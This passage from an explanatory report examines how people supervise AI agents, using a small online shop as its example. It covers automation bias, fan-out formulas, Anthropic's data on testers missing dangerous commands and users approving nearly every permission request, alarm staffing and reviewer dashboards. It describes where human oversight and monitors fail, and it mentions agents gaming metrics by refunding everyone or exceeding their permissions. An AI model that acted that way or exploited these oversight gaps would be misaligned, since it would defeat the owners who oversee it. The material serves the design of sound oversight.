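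People also check less when a machine seems to be checking for them. Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed the experiments on this in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency, or too little checking of an automated system, appears when other tasks compete for a person's attention. When a decision aid is imperfect, automation bias leads to errors of omission, such as the owner letting a wrong refund through because the shop's monitor didn't flag it, and errors of commission, such as refusing a good refund because the monitor flagged it. Experts show both complacency and bias. Simple practice doesn't cure complacency, and training or instructions don't prevent automation bias. The review predates today's agents, but an owner who checks refunds while packing parcels is working under the conditions it describes.

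Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 paid testers comes closest to the shop's situation. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more approval requests. That resembles Mackworth's decline, but tiredness can't explain most of the misses, because even fresh testers missed about 83%. The automatic classifier let 116 commands through, and the testers stopped only 6 of those, so adding them as a second check would have raised the total stopped from 937 to 943. A shop owner can probably do better by using information the classifier lacks, such as a phone call from the customer the day before.

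### How many agents one person can supervise

Robot researchers have a formula for this. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define neglect time as how long a robot can work without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction time is how long the operator needs to set it right again. The number of robots one person can operate, called fan-out, is then:

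fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

If an agent can run alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, the fan-out is 30/5 + 1, or seven. Each agent takes up one-seventh of the operator's time, so seven agents leave no time for anything else.

Tests with real operators have produced similar numbers. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) found that performance in a simulated search task improved little beyond about eight robots, and *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work in which one operator commanded between eight and twelve. But a stopped robot is easier to spot than a wrong refund, because an operator can see the robot on a map, while someone has to read the emails to judge the refund.

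If a reviewer needs 15 minutes of reading to understand what an agent has been doing, the fan-out drops from seven to three. Olsen and Goodrich also warn that interaction effort rises as an operator takes on more robots, partly because people can keep only a few things in mind at once. A robot may look effective when it isn't, for instance when it moves quickly towards its target but into a dead end. A shop agent that closes cases quickly by refunding everyone would look effective in the same way.

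The formula also assumes that the agents need attention one at a time. If the payment service changes its software and all seven agents raise an alarm at once, the reviewer starts on the first immediately, but the seventh waits 30 minutes. Together the agents wait 105 minutes, which costs €700 if each faulty agent does €400 of damage an hour.

Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, added such delays to a simulation of drones, including time in the queue, time to refocus on another vehicle, and time lost because the operator hadn't noticed that a vehicle needed help. The predicted number of drones one operator could handle fell by up to 67%, mainly because of the unnoticed problems. It still fell by 36% when the drones were highly automated and the operator dealt only with exceptions. The same reductions would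 cut seven shop agents to two or four, although nobody has shown that the percentages apply to software agents.

Fan-out also depends on the operator's judgment. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can run alone from how long a person thinks it can. The robot's ability sets the upper limit on fan-out, and the actual fan-out falls further below that limit as the person's estimate becomes less accurate. If a reviewer checks every agent after 15 minutes when 30 would be safe, the fan-out is four. A reviewer who believes an hour is safe would take on 13 agents and leave each of them alone for too long.

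An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* usually runs three or four coding agents at once and checks in when he needs to. When the work affects other teams, he reviews each item himself. He is one user, quoted in an article that promotes the product, but three or four is closer to the reduced estimates than to seven.

### Four hours of false alarms

Reviewing the 48 daily false alarms from a company's fifty shop agents takes four hours, at five minutes each. At 50 cents a minute, that costs €120 a day, or €2.40 per shop.

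However, the alarms come at all hours. A reviewer who works from 09:00 to 17:00 finds 32 waiting in the morning and, because new ones keep coming in, doesn't catch up until shortly after noon. An alarm raised just after 17:00 waits 16 hours or more. To answer every alarm promptly, the company needs someone on duty for all 168 hours of the week. That takes more than four full-time employees and costs €720 a day, most of which pays for time spent waiting for alarms.

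Real faults add to the work. If each agent has one fault per 100 hours, the fifty agents have 12 a day. Reviewing them takes another hour even at five minutes each, and repairing the damage will take longer. Automatic holds until morning would at least avoid the night shifts.

### What Claude Code users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* reports how people choose to supervise the company's coding agent. As users gain experience, they let the agent run without individual approvals in more sessions, but they also interrupt it more often. In 32% of interruptions, they supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

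Most of these agents run only briefly between prompts. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted at least about 25 minutes in early autumn 2025 and over 45 minutes by January 2026, then became somewhat shorter. The increase was smooth across model releases, so Anthropic suspects that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it. Interventions by Anthropic's own staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

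These figures leave out most of what a shop owner needs to know. Even a 45-minute turn began with a person's prompt and spans only one and a half of the shop agent's cycles. Anthropic also sees requests from other companies' agents, including heartbeat checks, but it can't link them into sessions, so it could classify each of the shop agent's refunds as low-risk and never see the total. It found signs of human involvement in 73% of tool calls from these agents, but treats that as an upper limit because the model that classified the calls sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

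The interruption rate doesn't measure how many errors users missed. Programmers can run code to see whether it works, but a shop owner can't test an apology that way. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust the agent from the start than those who gave up after 50.

Users approve nearly every permission request. Anthropic first reported a rate of 93% and then, in August 2026, 97%. Most requests were probably for safe commands, so the high rate doesn't prove that users are careless. But by June 2026, nearly half of active users of the command-line version had also set up rules that let the agent run almost any command without asking, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts switched off.

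When the agent presents a plan, users reject it 39% of the time, which suggests that they read plans more carefully than single commands. Some users may only prefer a different approach, so the figure doesn't measure how often they catch dangerous plans.

### Four ways to ask for a decision

| Method | Owner's time per day | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Approve each action | Four hours for all 960 actions, 14 minutes for the 14 refunds | Approval becomes a habit, and customers wait |
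| Approve a plan | A few minutes when something unusual happens | Later actions may depart from the plan |
| Review a sample | 12 minutes for 5% of actions | Finds most mistakes late or never |
| Answer alarms, with a default if nobody does | About five minutes per alarm | Misses whatever the monitor misses |

A Gartner guide published by ITmedia (2026) recommends having a person approve individual actions only where a wrong action would do more harm than the delay. It also suggests bringing in a person when the agent is uncertain, when it tries to exceed its permissions, or when a case involves a sensitive subject such as a legal claim. The rule on sensitive subjects applies however confident the agent appears, which protects the shop if the agent is wrong.

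Approving a whole plan works well for a batch of similar actions. In the mistaken lamp recall, the agent could have asked, "The supplier has recalled all lamps. Refund 12 customers €80 each?" The owner could then have checked one claim against the supplier's email, instead of reviewing 12 refunds that each looked reasonable. After approval, the harness should allow only the refunds on the list, so that the agent can't add more.

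A sample shows whether the agent's work is getting worse. If ten of the 960 daily actions are wrong, a random 5% sample has a 40% chance of including at least one of them, and a 97% chance over a week. But if the reviewer notices only 13.6% of the bad actions in the sample, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance of catching at least one falls to about 7% a day and 38% a week. The owner would do better to review all 14 refunds each day and sample only the routine emails.

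The owner has to decide in advance what happens if nobody answers an alarm. A refund should stay on hold, a routine delivery update can go out, and a permission should expire. If the default is always to continue, an alarm at 03:00 won't stop the agent unless someone is awake to respond.

Defaults designed for short tasks may not suit a persistent agent. When Claude Code's classifier has blocked three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands the decision to a person, or ends the process if no one is available. If the count carried over from one wake-up to the next, roughly four wrongly blocked actions a day would stop the shop agent after about five days. The shop would need to count blocks per day or per customer case instead.

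### What a returning reviewer needs to see

Suppose the owner last checked at 23:00 and returns at 08:00. The agent has taken 360 actions, which would take 90 minutes to read at 15 seconds each. *Attune* (2026), a paper about robot operators, notes that poor interfaces raise workload, weaken memory and draw attention to the wrong things. For the shop, one page with four items would be enough to start with:

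1. **The authorised goal.** "Refund damaged goods up to €100. Ask above that." The page shows the owner's own wording and its date, because the agent's summary of the goal may have drifted.
2. **Changes since the last review.** The agent has added two notes about customers and one about the courier. The model version and the refund limit are the same.
3. **Irreversible actions still waiting.** A €90 refund leaves the queue at 08:20, and an email that admits fault is waiting for approval. The action with the least time left comes first.
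4. **The reason for the alarm.** At 02:00 the agent proposed five refunds in one wake-up, when it normally proposes one at most. All five rely on the same new note, and the page links to the email behind it.

The third item is the most urgent, so if only minutes remain, the software should extend the hold while the owner reads the rest. The harness should fill in all four items from its own logs. If the monitor also recommends a decision, the page should probably show it after the evidence, so that the owner can form a view first. That order may reduce errors of commission, but training and instructions work poorly against automation bias, so the owner should test the order with a few invented alarms.

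### Is ordinary supervision enough?

Srikumar and her co-author Vinh Nguyen argue that companies are deploying agents faster than anyone is building ways to monitor them. They name three costs: storing and processing logs, running automatic checks, and paying people qualified to review the alarms. The records are also spread across companies that don't share them. Srikumar and Nguyen cite an internal agent at Meta that exposed sensitive data for two hours in March before anyone caught it.

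Timothy Lee takes the opposite view in Understanding AI's *Keeping AI agents under control doesn't seem very hard*. He found approving a coding agent's commands annoying and ineffective, often because he didn't understand them, and started giving it blanket permission. But employers don't approve everything their employees do either. They limit access, review important work before it takes effect, and introduce changes gradually. Lee thinks some of these methods work better with agents, because an employer can create a separate copy for each task and give it only the files that task requires. If the result is bad, the employer can delete the copy and try again.

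The overhead of automatic checks has fallen sharply. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic has reduced it from 23% to about 1% for one set of its classifiers. Anthropic now runs a check that uses little compute on everything, and a more intensive one only on what the first check flags. Anthropic similarly said in August 2026 that Claude Code's classifier, a different system, adds a small number of tokens per tool call, and the company has stopped charging most subscribers for them. If the shop spends €10 a day on its model, a 1% overhead costs 10 cents. Its share of the human review costs €2.40, even without anyone on duty at night.

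Springdrift's small logs showed that storage needn't be expensive for a small business. A bank with thousands of agents will need far more storage, but its main difficulty may be making sense of the records. Srikumar and Nguyen point to network monitoring, where companies may record one data packet in 1,000. At that rate, the shop would record about one of its agent's actions a day, which is almost useless for finding a wrong refund. They also suggest monitoring most heavily where mistakes do the most harm, which suits the shop better.

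Human review has not become less demanding in the same way. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a 71% burnout rate among security analysts. Burnout has many causes, so this figure doesn't measure the effect of false alarms, but it is a reason to be wary of plans that require a reviewer to handle dozens of them every day.

Lee's argument is strongest for work that an agent can finish in isolation, such as a piece of code, because the owner can wait for the result without watching each step. The shop agent's work is ongoing, so there is no final result to wait for, and deleting the agent doesn't take back the emails it has sent. Lee's methods still help, because refund limits and two-hour holds reduce the monitoring the shop needs. But the lamp refunds were all below the €100 limit, and a hold would have stopped them only if someone had noticed them during it.

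The owner could introduce the agent gradually by letting it refund up to €20 in the first month, reviewing every refund, and raising the limit if few are wrong. A new clerk goes through a trial period like this once, but the agent needs another each time its supplier changes the model.
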